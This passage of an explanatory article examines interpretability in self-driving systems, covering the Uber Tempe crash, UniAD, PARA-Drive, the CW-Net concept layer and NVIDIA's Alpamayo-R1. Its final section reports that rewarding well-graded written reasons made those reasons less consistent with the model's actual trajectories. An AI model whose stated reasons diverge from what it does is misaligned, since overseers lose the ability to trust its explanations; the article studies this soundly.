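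| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Recognizes an emergency, suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert, plans a gradual slowdown |

The system based each forecast on an object's class and its earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever the class changed. It then predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane and that an unknown object would stay still. Neither prediction fits someone walking across the road. The system could forecast a crossing away from a crosswalk only while it classified the person as a pedestrian, and NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* states that it never classified the woman as a pedestrian.

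The braking limits show how much the bad forecasts mattered. The system could brake at up to 7 m/s² and needed 1.4 seconds to reach that rate. Going by the recorded speeds, the car was about 50 metres from the point of impact 2.6 seconds before the collision and could have stopped in about 42 metres. At 1.2 seconds before, it was about 22 metres away and could no longer stop within those limits.

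Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking, to keep false alarms from causing violent stops. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Hard braking no longer could, so the system planned a gentle slowdown, and the car hit the woman at about 39 mph. The human operator, who was supposed to intervene, had been looking down while her phone streamed a television show. The NTSB also faulted Uber's safety culture and its supervision of operators.

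Because Uber knew where the system had gone wrong, it could change the software to keep an object's earlier positions when the object's class changed, and remove the delay. It then tested the new version, which included other changes too, on the sensor data from the crash. According to the NTSB, Uber reported that this version classified the woman as a pedestrian from 88 metres away and would have begun braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact.

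A single end-to-end network would have left investigators with the sensor recordings, the planned trajectories and, if someone had saved them, the network's internal activations. The trajectories would show that the planned route continued ahead, but not whether the network had failed to detect the woman, predicted her path incorrectly, or done both correctly and still failed to respond. Investigators could replay the recording with parts of the image altered, as NVIDIA did with PilotNet, but they would have to guess which alterations to try.

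A network with no list of classes might not have had this fault, because no class change could erase an object's history. The system in the Tempe crash needed that history and lost it at the same interface that investigators could read.

### A cost for every place and time

Researchers at the same Uber division and the University of Toronto tried to keep readable outputs while training the whole system together. *End-to-end Interpretable Neural Motion Planner* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2021) describes their Neural Motion Planner, which takes a detailed map and ten sweeps from a lidar (a laser scanner). A shared network turns these into features, which feed two branches. One branch outputs a box around each vehicle and a forecast of its motion. The other outputs a cost volume, which assigns a number to every place around the car at several moments over the next three seconds.

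The planner samples many trajectories that the car could physically follow and chooses the cheapest:

s* = argmin over s of Σ_t c^t(s^t)

Here s^t is the car's position at time t on a candidate trajectory s, and c^t(s^t) is the learned cost of being there at that time. Suppose a cyclist is drifting into the lane ahead and the planner has sampled three trajectories. With invented costs, the choice might look like this:

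| Trajectory | Cost at 1 s | Cost at 2 s | Cost at 3 s | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 2 | 10 | 90 | 102 |
| Move left | 3 | 25 | 12 | 40 |
| Brake | 4 | 6 | 8 | 18 |

The car brakes. An engineer can see that keeping speed lost because of one expensive place at 3 seconds.

Nobody can label the correct cost of each place, so training compares the human driver's trajectory with sampled alternatives. For each alternative, it adds up this penalty over time and then corrects the worst case:

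max(0, human cost − alternative cost + distance + violation)

The distance is the gap between the two positions, and the violation is a fixed amount added when the alternative breaks a traffic rule or hits something. Suppose the human's position has a cost of 8, the alternative has a cost of 12, they are 3 metres apart and the violation is 10. The penalty is then 8 − 12 + 3 + 10 = 9. Training reduces it to zero by making the alternative's cost at least 13 higher than that of the human's choice.

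Zeng and colleagues tested the planner open-loop on 1,000 recorded scenarios from North American cities.

| Planner | Distance from human path at 3 s (m) | Collisions within 3 s (%) | Lane violations within 3 s (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation network with the same kind of backbone | 1.92 | 1.72 | 5.38 |
| Hand-set costs on detected objects | 2.99 | 2.21 | 5.02 |
| Follow the lane and the car ahead | 2.80 | 2.39 | 0.64 |
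| Neural Motion Planner | 2.35 | 0.78 | 2.99 |

The imitation network stayed closer to the human path, but its plans collided more than twice as often. The hand-set costs used only three values, for road, objects and everything else, so they are a weak test of how well a readable rule could perform.

The boxes and forecasts seem to have contributed little to this result. Without them in training, and without the violation term, 1.42 per cent of plans led to a collision. Adding the boxes reduced that to 1.40 per cent, and then adding the violation term reduced it to 0.78 per cent. The boxes did reduce lane violations, from 3.85 to 3.26 per cent.

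The boxes have clear meanings but never enter the cost calculation, because the two branches are parallel. The planner could draw a box around a cyclist and still assign a low cost to the same spot. The cost volume does determine the trajectory, but like a heat map, it shows which places to avoid without giving the reason.

A later planner from the same group, described in *Perceive, Predict, and Plan* (Sadat, Casas and colleagues, 2020), closes this gap by predicting which places different kinds of road user will occupy and using those predictions explicitly as planning costs. If the display shows a cyclist in the lane, driving there raises the plan's cost. The researchers report safer trajectories and closer imitation of human drivers than earlier planners achieved, in tests that included closed-loop simulation.

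### UniAD's chain of modules

UniAD links more tasks in one trained network. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*, first convert the camera images into bird's-eye-view features, a grid of numbers describing the surroundings from above. Five modules then work on them:

1. Tracking detects other road users and follows them from frame to frame.
2. Mapping marks lanes, dividers, crossings and the drivable area.
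3. Motion forecasting predicts several possible paths for each road user.
4. Occupancy prediction marks which cells of the grid will be occupied at each future moment.
5. The planner outputs the car's own trajectory.

The modules mostly pass each other queries, which are lists of numbers shaped by training. A person sees a box or lane line decoded from a query, but the next module receives the query itself, which can contain information missing from the decoded output. The planner combines a query representing the car with a command such as "turn left" and uses the bird's-eye-view features directly.

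Once the planner has produced a trajectory, a separate step adjusts it to minimize

λ_coord × distance from the original plan + λ_obs × closeness to occupied cells

The two λ values set how strongly the adjustment favours the original plan or open space. This step uses the predicted occupancy map, so the same map a person sees can directly change the route.

Hu and colleagues trained versions with different modules and compared their plans on nuScenes recordings:

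| Modules trained | Average displacement error (m) | Collisions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Planner only | 1.131 | 0.773 |
| Tracking, mapping, motion and planner | 1.014 | 0.717 |
| All five, linked | 1.004 | 0.430 |
| All five, as separate branches | 1.154 | 0.941 |

The linked modules reduced displacement error by 11 per cent compared with the planner alone. Adding occupancy prediction barely changed the displacement error but cut collisions by 40 per cent. At least on this open-loop test, the readable outputs did not reduce performance.

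The collision figures are too uncertain to justify three decimal places. In *PARA-Drive*, Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues (2024) found two defects in the usual nuScenes collision test. It ignored which way the car was pointing, and its half-metre grid was so coarse that it counted near misses as hits. Correcting both reduced UniAD's measured collision rate from 0.20 to 0.08 per cent. Differences of a few tenths of a per cent between versions of UniAD could therefore be partly due to flaws in the test.

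### Whether the displayed map affects the plan

Training with a mapping task can improve a planner even if the finished planner never uses the map, because the task may produce better shared features. UniAD's module comparison uses separately trained networks, so it can't show whether the planner uses the map or only benefits from better features.

The final adjustment step shows more clearly that the occupancy map affects the route, because it operates only after training. When Hu and colleagues ran the planner with and without this step, the adjustment cut collisions from 1.39 to 1.05 per cent at 3 seconds and from 0.30 to 0.13 per cent at 1 second. It also moved the plans farther from the human path, by 10 centimetres at 1 second.

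Hu and colleagues present cases in which the planned trajectory remained reasonable although tracking had missed an object, and they count this as a strength of the design. It may well benefit passengers, but it also means that when an object is missing from the display, an investigator can't conclude that the planner had no information about it.

PARA-Drive, from NVIDIA, runs mapping, motion forecasting, occupancy prediction and planning side by side. The planner uses only the shared bird's-eye-view features and a command, so switching off the map module at run time can't change the trajectory. According to the PARA-Drive project page, no module depends on another, and deactivating some of them at run time makes the system faster. Weng and colleagues report a speed gain of nearly three times.

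They also write that this comes "without compromising on interpretability", which is hard to accept if interpretability means knowing why the car acted. A displayed pedestrian would show that the shared features contained enough information to detect the pedestrian, but not that the planner used that information. The map module therefore fails the test of dependence by design.

The modules still matter during training. When Weng and colleagues left out mapping, plans sometimes went off the lane or the road, even though displacement error and collisions did not necessarily get worse. With all the modules, PARA-Drive's displacement error was up to 28.8 per cent lower than that of earlier models, and its collision rate up to 43.3 per cent lower. These results conflict with UniAD's poor result for separate branches, though the two groups' networks also differ in other ways. *DriveTransformer*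 (2025) criticises PARA-Drive for using only open-loop tests.

Separate branches were also common in industry. In 2023, before Tesla released the end-to-end V12, Hu and colleagues listed Mobileye, Tesla and NVIDIA as companies whose products attached several task-specific branches to a shared network. A company's statement that its system outputs objects and lanes therefore doesn't show whether the planner uses them. To show that, the company would have to publish how the modules are connected, or the results of tests that change an output and check whether the trajectory changes.

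Other designs tie the plan more closely to the predicted maps and forecasts. *UnsDrive* (2026) adds a training penalty for trajectories that are inconsistent with the predicted occupancy. The penalty cut open-loop displacement error by 18 per cent and collisions by 46 per cent. *UncAD* (2025) estimates how uncertain its predicted map is and gives the planner that estimate. It reports 15 per cent less displacement error and 17 per cent fewer collisions than VAD, but it also lets the planner consider several manoeuvres, which may account for some of the improvement.

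### Changing a forecast inside the network

A network may forecast other vehicles' movements internally even if it doesn't output those forecasts. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for such forecasts and altered them to see whether the plan changed.

One study examined a policy trained by imitation, a policy trained by reinforcement learning, and SMART, a model that predicts the trajectories of many vehicles at once. All three received vehicle positions and a map, not camera images. For each model, the researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activations. One probe predicted which cell of an 8-by-8 grid another vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later. Another did the same for the policy's own car, and the researchers treated its output as the car's plan.

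The forecasts often came too late. Before simulated collisions, the imitation policy's signal for the area near the car became clear only in the final second. In Tempe, the system had detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact. The reinforcement-learning policy showed a similar pattern, though it crashed too rarely to provide much data. Both policies might have encoded the danger earlier, since a linear probe can miss information that a network stores in a more complicated form.

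A further test suggests that the policies relied on other vehicles inappropriately. With all other vehicles removed from a scene, the car left the road more often and made less progress toward its goal, although an empty road should be easier. The problem was less severe in policies trained on more data.

For the intervention, the team altered the activations g_o that represent one other vehicle:

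new g_o = g_o + (α / |S|) × Σ_s w^s

Each w^s is the direction that moves the probe's prediction toward a chosen grid cell for future time s, |S| is the number of future times, and α sets the strength of the change. In 147 cases, the team moved the other vehicle's forecast into the car's path and checked whether the plan avoided it. In 34 cases, they replaced a wrong forecast with the correct one.

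| Model | Cases | Plan changed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation policy | 59 | 36 | 61% |
| Reinforcement-learning policy | 58 | 37 | 64% |
| SMART | 64 | 40 | 63% |

These results are decent evidence that the internal forecasts influence planning. But the plan is a probe's output, so the table doesn't show how often the car would have steered or braked differently. A change rate of about 60 per cent is hard to judge without knowing how often a random change of the same size would change the plan. Only five of the reinforcement-learning cases tested a corrected forecast, which is too few to say how reliably better predictions improve that policy's plans.

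### Separate modules in an indoor robot

MoNet applies the idea of a modular network to a small robot car driving through corridors and intersections while avoiding collisions. Seong and Shim (2024), in *Self-Supervised Interpretable End-to-End Learning via Latent Functional Modularity*, divide the network into three parts:

- Perception: z = P(o)
- Planning: h = Q(z)
- Control: a = R(z, h)

The observation o consists of a camera image and a small route map, z is a list of features, h is a "latent decision", and a contains the steering and throttle commands. The control module adds h to features computed from z, so a different decision can produce a different command from the same image.

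MoNet's training encourages similar decisions in similar surroundings and different decisions elsewhere, without labels such as "turn left" or "go straight". Seong and Shim report that MoNet outperformed other networks by 7 to 28 per cent on a measure of how specific its decisions are to each task.

The latent decision is still a list of numbers. To turn it into words, Seong and Shim train a separate classifier that assigns a probability to each task. They measure uncertainty by calculating the entropy of these probabilities. If the classifier gives two tasks 50 per cent each, the entropy is 1 bit; if it gives them 99 and 1 per cent, the entropy is about 0.08 bits. An operator could use the entropy to notice when the robot is undecided at an intersection.

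The robot's action can depend on h, but the label is a post hoc explanation because the control module never receives it. The control module also receives z directly, so the robot might turn left mainly because of the image features, whatever h contains. Replacing h with a decision recorded during a right turn, while keeping the image the same, would show how much h affects the action.

### Driving from the readable outputs alone

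A planner that receives only the readable outputs has to use them. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) connected 16 such planners, built from textbook methods, to UniAD. The planners received UniAD's detected objects, forecasts, predicted occupancy and road area, along with the car's own motion and a navigation command, but none of UniAD's internal queries. UniAD's perception was unchanged, so any difference in driving came from the planner.

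Look tested the textbook planners closed-loop in HUGSIM, a simulator that reconstructs real drives as realistic camera images and inserts extra cars. UniAD's own planner scored 32.0 out of 100. Nine textbook planners scored higher and seven scored lower. The best, which scored 41.8, first searches for a path around stationary obstacles, then calculates steering and speed while checking the car's position at each moment against the forecasts.

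The gain was largest with stationary cars, which UniAD's planner hit in 31 of 80 scenarios and the best textbook planner hit in 13. UniAD's readable outputs evidently contained information that its learned planner did not use well. When other cars steered at the vehicle, the textbook planner did no better, because UniAD's forecasts did not include the turn. The textbook planner also left the route more often at turns, where the predicted road area often lacked the correct branch.

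HUGSIM may overstate how well the textbook planner drives, because the simulator doesn't penalize driving in the oncoming lane, which makes it easier to pass a stopped car. On nuPlan, which does penalize this and supplies exact object positions, the same planner scored 81.6, while a simpler one that followed the lane scored 90.0.

Published scores on the same HUGSIM scenarios don't show that readable outputs generally help or hurt performance. UniAD and VAD both predict maps and the motion of other vehicles, but they scored 32.1 and 16.1 in an independent evaluation. WA-JEPA, a newer model, has the highest score, 44.9, but it differs from both in many ways besides its outputs. Training data can distort such comparisons even more. The planner in *AutoE2E* (2026), which lacks UniAD's chain of modules, had about a fifth of UniAD's error at 3 seconds on one set of recordings. The paper attributes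 the gap to training data, because its planner had trained on that type of data and UniAD had not.

The comparison on nuPlan is more informative because every planner receives the same object positions. On difficult scenarios with reacting traffic, a learned planner called Diffusion Planner scored 69.2, the best textbook planner scored 79.3, and Diffusion Planner with a rule-based refinement step scored 82.0. The scenarios came from cases that an earlier rule-based planner had handled poorly, so the selection probably didn't favour rule-based planners.

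Look also used the substitution to investigate crashes. UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of them, the textbook planner completed the route with the same perception, so better planning could have prevented those crashes. In 131, both planners hit a car, and the cause could lie in perception, planning or both. Rerunning the planners with the simulator's true object positions would help separate these causes, but Look has not yet done so.

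## The concept layer tested in a Motional robotaxi

Look's textbook planners had to use UniAD's readable outputs because they received nothing else. A concept layer imposes the same restriction inside a trained network. Each of its units stands for a named concept, such as "close to cyclist", and the network can compute its decision only from those units. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) described the general design in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. One of their networks graded arthritis from knee X-rays by first predicting features such as bone spurs, so a doctor could correct a wrong feature and see whether the grade changed.

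Researchers at MIT and the robotaxi company Motional put a concept layer into a planner and tested it in a real car. They describe the design, called the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram et al., 2024). The paper first appeared as a preprint, and *Nature* published it on September 2, 2026.

### Replacing the planner's last layer

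Like the Neural Motion Planner, Motional's planner chooses among candidate trajectories. For each candidate, the network computes a list of numbers, called features, and its last layer turns them into a score called the reward. The car follows the candidate with the highest reward. The features have no labels, so an engineer can see that braking scored higher than continuing, but not why.

CW-Net replaces this last layer with two new ones. The first, a concept classifier, turns the features into a value between 0 and 1 for each concept. The second, a reward layer, computes the reward from the concept values alone. The rest of the network is frozen, so its weights do not change during training.

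Two losses train the new layers. One penalizes the classifier when its outputs differ from the concept labels in the training data, which ties each unit to a named concept. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* (2026), that data consisted of 130 million driving scenes, each labelled with several concepts. The other loss penalizes CW-Net for departing from the original planner's decisions, which keeps the car driving as it did before.

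These two aims can conflict. Suppose the original planner slows down on wet roads and no concept covers rain. The concept loss doesn't train the classifier to pass on information about rain, but the other loss does, because CW-Net can't reproduce the slowdown without it.

CW-Net grew out of a design that used examples instead of named concepts. *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes* (Kenny, 2023) introduced the Prototype-Wrapper Network (PW-Net), which wraps around a trained policy and compares the current situation with stored examples, called prototypes. Much like the bird classifier that Rudin cites, it might explain a left turn by showing a stored example of a similar bend. PW-Net performed no worse than the networks it wrapped. In a user study, people shown its prototypes were better at judging when to trust the system, and did better at their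 task, than people given standard explanations or none.

A person has to pick PW-Net's prototypes, although *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes choosing them automatically from a policy's recorded behaviour. The viewer also has to work out what a prototype has in common with the current scene, whereas an accurately named concept removes that guesswork.

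### Two trajectories scored through three concepts

In its simplest form, the new reward layer is a weighted sum:

reward(τ) = Σ_k w_k × c_k(τ)

Here τ is a candidate trajectory, c_k(τ) is the value of concept k for that candidate, and w_k is the concept's learned weight. Suppose the planner is comparing two candidates using the weights below, which are invented for illustration.

| Concept | Weight | Value, keep speed | Contribution | Value, brake | Contribution |
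|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching stopped vehicle | −4 | 0.9 | −3.6 | 0.3 | −1.2 |
| Close to cyclist | −3 | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| Making progress | +2 | 0.8 | +1.6 | 0.2 | +0.4 |
| Reward | | | −2.6 | | −1.1 |

Braking has the higher reward, so the car brakes. To find out whether the stopped vehicle caused the braking, an engineer can set that concept to zero for both candidates and add up the rest. Keeping speed then scores 1.0 and braking scores 0.1, so the car would have continued. If the engineer sets the cyclist concept to zero instead, braking still scores higher, at −0.8 compared with −2.0 for keeping speed. This intervention takes seconds and would be much harder with unlabelled features.

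The example also shows why a high value on a dashboard can mislead. If "close to cyclist" were 0.9 for both candidates, it would lower each reward by 2.7 and not affect the choice. A driver who saw the high value might still reasonably conclude that the car was braking for the cyclist. In a weighted sum, a concept's effect on the choice is its weight multiplied by the difference in its value between candidates, and a list of current concept values includes neither the weight nor the difference.

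### Nearly unchanged driving and unreliable concepts

The concept layer seems to have reduced driving performance very little. In *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (2026), Momchil Tomov, a Motional engineer and one of the senior researchers on the project, puts the difference from leading planners in simulation at less than 1 per cent. The second training loss is meant to keep this difference small by rewarding CW-Net for copying a planner that already drives well.

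The classifier was much less impressive. Kenny and colleagues' 2024 preprint reports a precision of 23 per cent and a recall of 77 per cent. Precision is the share of the classifier's detections that are real, and recall is the share of real cases that it detects. If a concept applied in 100 scenes, a classifier with these figures would detect 77 of them and raise about 258 false alarms.

When a concept is rare, such figures may look worse than the classifier deserves. Suppose cyclists are close in 200 of 10,000 scenes. A classifier that catches 154 of them has a recall of 77 per cent. If it also wrongly reports a cyclist in 5 per cent of the other scenes, its precision is only about 24 per cent, even though it is right in about 95 per cent of all scenes. That may be a respectable benchmark result, but a safety driver sees the warnings one at a time and would find more than three in four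 of them false.

The figures may have improved since the preprint, but the validation results accompanying the *Nature* article still show classification errors, according to The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* (2026).

Surprisingly, the planner can drive almost as well as before when it has to decide through concepts that are so often wrong. This may be partly because precision and recall count yes-or-no answers, whereas the reward layer can use the exact values. A false alarm that raises a concept equally for every candidate also does no harm, as with the cyclist above. The units may also carry useful information that their labels don't describe, which would be more troubling.

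### Three tests in the car

CW-Net drove the car on a private test track with a safety driver at the wheel. The researchers also used recordings from public roads around Las Vegas in online studies, but a person was driving the car when those were made. CW-Net has therefore not been shown steering a car through public traffic. Tomov writes that the team collected data in both places, which is compatible with MIT News placing the vehicle tests on a private track.

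All three tests involved the car stopping. Tomov notes that the planner was an earlier experimental version with known gaps, so its faults aren't evidence about Motional's current robotaxis.

In a test where the car stopped near parked cars, Kenny and colleagues ran a parallel version of CW-Net, whose concepts did not affect the car's decision. The display was therefore a post hoc explanation, with the same weakness as PARA-Drive's map. It could show that the planner contained information about nearby vehicles, but the car would have stopped in the same way if every concept had been wrong.

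In another test, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the safety driver blamed the cone. The display gave "approaching stopped vehicle" as the reason, although no vehicle was there. When the researchers took the cone away, the car still stopped.

Removing the cone refuted the driver's explanation, but it didn't confirm the other one, because anything except the cone could still have caused the stop. Tomov writes that the planner was "hallucinating" a stopped vehicle on the basis of its training data. That may be right, but the unit could also have been responding to some feature of the track that tends to accompany stopped vehicles in the recordings. Setting the unit to zero and recomputing the rewards would show whether the unit caused the stop. Finding out what had activated it would take further changes to the scene.

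This test also shows how a concept layer changes the consequences of an error. A false "stopped vehicle" would only mislead the driver in the parallel version, but it can stop the car once the reward layer depends on that unit.

The third and most instructive test involved a cyclist. The car reliably stopped for the cyclist, and the driver assumed that the planner had accounted for the cyclist. But the value for "close to cyclist" stayed low, and the driver began to take more care. According to The Rundown, investigators later established that the perception system had detected the cyclist, but this version of the planner was not set up to receive cyclists as an input. The planner was choosing trajectories that would have led to a collision, and a separate backup system was overriding them and braking.

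The driver was right to be cautious, though nothing in the car's movement would have prompted caution. A low value alone was ambiguous, because a classifier that misses 23 per cent of real cases will sometimes show one when the planner is working properly. The driver could decide that the car needed watching without resolving that ambiguity, but the engineers had to resolve it using records from the perception and braking systems, just as the NTSB needed Uber's records after the Tempe crash.

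If no information about cyclists reached the planner, a unit inside the planner could not detect them, despite its label. Its value must have responded to something else during training, perhaps a type of road where cyclists are common. The display was useful here because the value happened to be low. On a road that resembled the training scenes with cyclists, the value might have been high even though the unit still could not detect them, and the driver would have felt reassured.

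### How far the explanations are causally faithful

Tomov calls CW-Net's explanations "causally faithful" because the final stage of the planner, the reward layer, can act only on the concepts. In the main version of CW-Net, the planner would therefore choose the same trajectory if the concept values were the same. This is an advantage over heat maps and over modules that run alongside a planner.

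But Tomov goes further, writing, "If the car brakes, it's because a given concept triggered it." The cyclist test in the same article is a counterexample, because the backup system stopped the car and the concepts played no part. A concept layer explains only the planner's choices, and other systems can also move or stop the vehicle. An accurate display would also have to show when another system has taken over.

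A second limit is that the concepts may not explain the original planner's decisions. The wrapped planner keeps the original model's frozen weights but has a new final stage, trained to imitate the old one. MIT News emphasizes that CW-Net leaves the original model unaltered, which is true only of those weights. If the wrapped planner drives the car, its concepts are part of how it decides, but if a company keeps the original planner in the car and uses CW-Net to interpret it, Rudin's objection applies again, since the two planners may disagree in exactly the unusual scenes that need explaining.

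The hardest problem is whether each unit carries information only about its labeled concept. Researchers who study concept bottlenecks use the term "leakage" when a unit passes on other information as well. That information may help with the final decision directly or belong to a different concept.

This could happen in the planner above if "approaching stopped vehicle" had a value of 0.69 in dry weather and 0.61 in rain. A display that reports "yes" above 0.5 would look the same in both cases. With a weight of −4, however, the difference would change the reward by 0.32, which is enough to decide between two closely matched trajectories. An engineer who traced the decision would find that the "stopped vehicle" unit had tipped it, even though it was rain that had changed the unit's value.

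How a network is trained affects how easily this happens. In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) start from the finding that the final predictor does better when it learns from the concept classifier's probabilities than from the true concept labels, but the concept predictions become less accurate and correcting them by hand becomes less useful. They suggest that the list of concepts may leave out something the task requires, or that the classifier may be too simple to capture how the concepts depend on one another.

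A driving planner is very vulnerable to the first cause because no short list of phrases covers everything a good driver responds to, and CW-Net's second loss trains it to match a planner that was not limited to such a list. Havasi and colleagues suggest adding a separate channel for the missing information, so that it is no longer encoded in the named concepts. That would protect the meaning of "close to cyclist", but part of every decision would then pass through unnamed units. Sparse autoencoders instead look for concepts without a prepared list, and someone then has to name them.

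Apart from leakage, a label can be wrong because the unit predicts its concept from the wrong evidence, as the cyclist unit must have done. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) test for this in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* by changing parts of the input that should be irrelevant to a concept and checking whether the prediction changes. The prediction changed in many of the models they examined. An equivalent test for a car would change the weather, the street or the traffic in a recorded scene while keeping the same cyclist in the same place.

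Two further experiments would largely settle how much CW-Net leaks. The first is to round every concept value to 0 or 1 before it reaches the reward layer, which removes the fine differences that can carry hidden information. If driving got much worse, the planner had been relying on either hidden information or legitimate degrees of confidence. The second is to replace the classifier's outputs with the correct labels. If the planner's units represented their labeled concepts, it should drive at least as well. If it drove worse, the reward layer must have adapted to something else in the classifier's outputs, either leaked information or the classifier's habitual mistakes.

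Until someone publishes such results, the small loss in driving performance is hard to interpret. It could mean that a handful of readable concepts is nearly enough for this planner to drive. But given the 23 per cent precision reported in the preprint, it seems at least as likely that the concept layer also carries information that the planner uses and the concepts don't describe.

### Whether the explanations help people

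The title of the *Nature* article claims that explanations improve people's mental models, meaning their expectations of what the car will do. The researchers tested this online as well as in the car. The Rundown reports that in one study, nine experts from Motional and 30 non-experts predicted the vehicle's behaviour. Another study, with 99 participants after attention checks, compared concept explanations with information about speed and steering. People predicted better with the concepts in both studies, and in the larger one this included surprising events. MIT News calls the improvement significant, which makes chance an unlikely explanation but doesn't show how much the improvement would matter on the road.

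The comparison with speed and steering is sensible because it controls for the possibility that any extra display would help, but it doesn't show that faithfulness helps. A person was driving the car in the public-road recordings, so the concept layer can't have caused its movements. The label "approaching stopped vehicle" is useful to a viewer as a description of the scene, and might have been just as useful coming from a separate detector with no connection to the planner. Testing whether faithfulness helps would require a group that saw equally plausible labels from such a detector, and scenes in which the detector and the concept layer disagreed.

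Predicting a system's output is also different from catching its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. People who could see the workings of a model with few inputs were better at predicting its output, but worse at noticing and correcting its large errors on unusual apartments, such as one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms. They were probably overloaded with information and paid less attention to the apartment while studying the formula.

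In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) studied people working with an AI system about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Neither experiment involved driving, and both gave people time to think, but they are still a reason not to treat the online CW-Net studies as evidence that drivers would intervene when they should. The cyclist test comes closer to such evidence because the driver did change behaviour, but it is one case on a closed track.

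Evidence from driving suggests that the content of an explanation matters. In *Why Did My Car Just Do That?*, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2015) had people use a simulated car that braked automatically. People drove worse when a message told them what the car was doing, such as "Car is braking", and better when it gave the reason, such as "Obstacle ahead", which they also preferred. Those who heard both drove most safely but felt worse about the experience. CW-Net's concepts resemble the reasons, which counts in their favour. But CW-Net presents them as several changing probabilities, whereas Koo's drivers heard a short spoken message and could keep their eyes on the road.

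The CW-Net team acknowledges this difficulty. According to The Rundown, the team's project page describes the system as a proof of concept tested in limited scenarios with one type of planner. The team also reports there that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities, and warns that a production display must not distract them. Engineers reviewing a recorded stop have that time, but a safety driver who looks down to check whether the planner has detected a cyclist has to stop watching the cyclist to do so.

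## Driving models that write down their reasons

CW-Net can explain a stop only with the concepts on its list, whereas a written sentence can mention anything, including a toll gate or a truck blocking half the lane. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes in images and text and produces text and a trajectory. Many recent driving VLAs write a reason, such as "slow down because a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk", before planning a path. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists interpretability as a clear advantage of these models, but it also lists aligning the reasoning with the control of the car as an unsolved problem. Even a reason written before the path is a post hoc explanation if the path doesn't depend on it.

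### How Alpamayo-R1 produces a sentence and a trajectory

NVIDIA's model, which *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes, handles each scene as one sequence in a fixed order:

[camera images, recent motion, reason, trajectory]

The model computes each part from everything before it. Its backbone, a vision-language model called Cosmos-Reason, turns the images into tokens (small units that the network processes as lists of numbers), then writes the reason one token at a time. The reason is usually a single sentence giving a decision and its cause, such as moving right because a stopped truck blocks the left of the lane.

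A separate module then generates the trajectory from the backbone's stored activations for the images, the recent motion and the sentence. Unlike CW-Net's reward layer, this module can plan from the images without using the sentence.

The plan consists of 64 pairs of numbers, an acceleration and a path curvature for each tenth of a second, which a formula for the car's motion converts into positions. The module generates them by flow matching, a method closely related to the diffusion models that produce images. In training, the human driver's controls a are mixed with random noise ε in the proportion t:

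a_t = t × a + (1 − t) × ε

The module learns to predict the direction from the noise to the real controls, a − ε. On the road it starts from pure noise and moves in the predicted direction v in small steps:

next a = a_t + 0.1 × v(a_t, scene, reason)

Suppose one acceleration starts as random noise with a value of 0.8, and the right value is −2. It needs to change by −2.8, so ten steps of −0.28 bring it to −2. Different starting noise can lead to different plans for the same scene.

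NVIDIA trained the model in three stages:

1. The backbone and the trajectory module learned to imitate recorded trajectories.
2. The model learned to write reasons by imitating labels on 700,000 video segments.
3. Reinforcement learning compared several outputs for the same scene and made the ones with above-average rewards more likely.

NVIDIA found that earlier datasets contained vague advice, such as being cautious, and causes that became visible only after the decision. For the second stage, its labellers therefore had to find the causes in the two seconds before the decision. They then watched the next six seconds and picked the driver's action from a fixed list, which includes yielding and changing lanes. People labelled roughly a tenth of the data, and large models such as GPT-5 labelled the rest. Nobody asked the drivers why they had acted, so the reasons in even the best labels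 are inferences.

### What the reasons added to the driving

NVIDIA trained two versions of the model on the same recordings, one with written reasons and one with trajectories only. In open-loop tests, each version produced six plans per scene, and only the plan closest to the human driver's path was scored. Training with reasons reduced the average error over six seconds from 0.834 to 0.794 metres on ordinary scenes and from 0.994 to 0.868 metres on difficult ones.

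NVIDIA also ran both versions closed-loop in 75 difficult simulated scenarios. The share of runs that left the road fell from 17 to 11 per cent. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4 to 3 per cent, a change well within the margin of error. The distance driven between such events rose from 0.38 to 0.50 km, but when NVIDIA counted only the close encounters that the car had caused, the two versions were almost equal, at 0.86 and 0.87 km. Writing down reasons seems to bring a real but modest improvement, mostly in keeping the car on the road.

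The complete model takes 99 milliseconds to produce each plan, compared with 29 for the version without reasons. Writing a 40-token reason accounts for the other 70 milliseconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about a metre.

The third training stage gives the first hint that the quality of a model's reasons can differ from the quality of its plans. NVIDIA tried different rewards on a small version of the model. Another AI model graded the reasons from 0 to 5 by comparing them with the labels. A program checked consistency by converting each trajectory into simple actions, such as braking or steering left, and comparing them with the behaviour described in the text.

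| Training | ADE (m) | Grade of reasons | Text and plan consistent | Close encounters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 2.12 | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9 |
| Reward for good reasons | 2.19 | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8 |
| Also for consistency | 1.92 | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2 |
| Also for safety | 1.94 | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7 |

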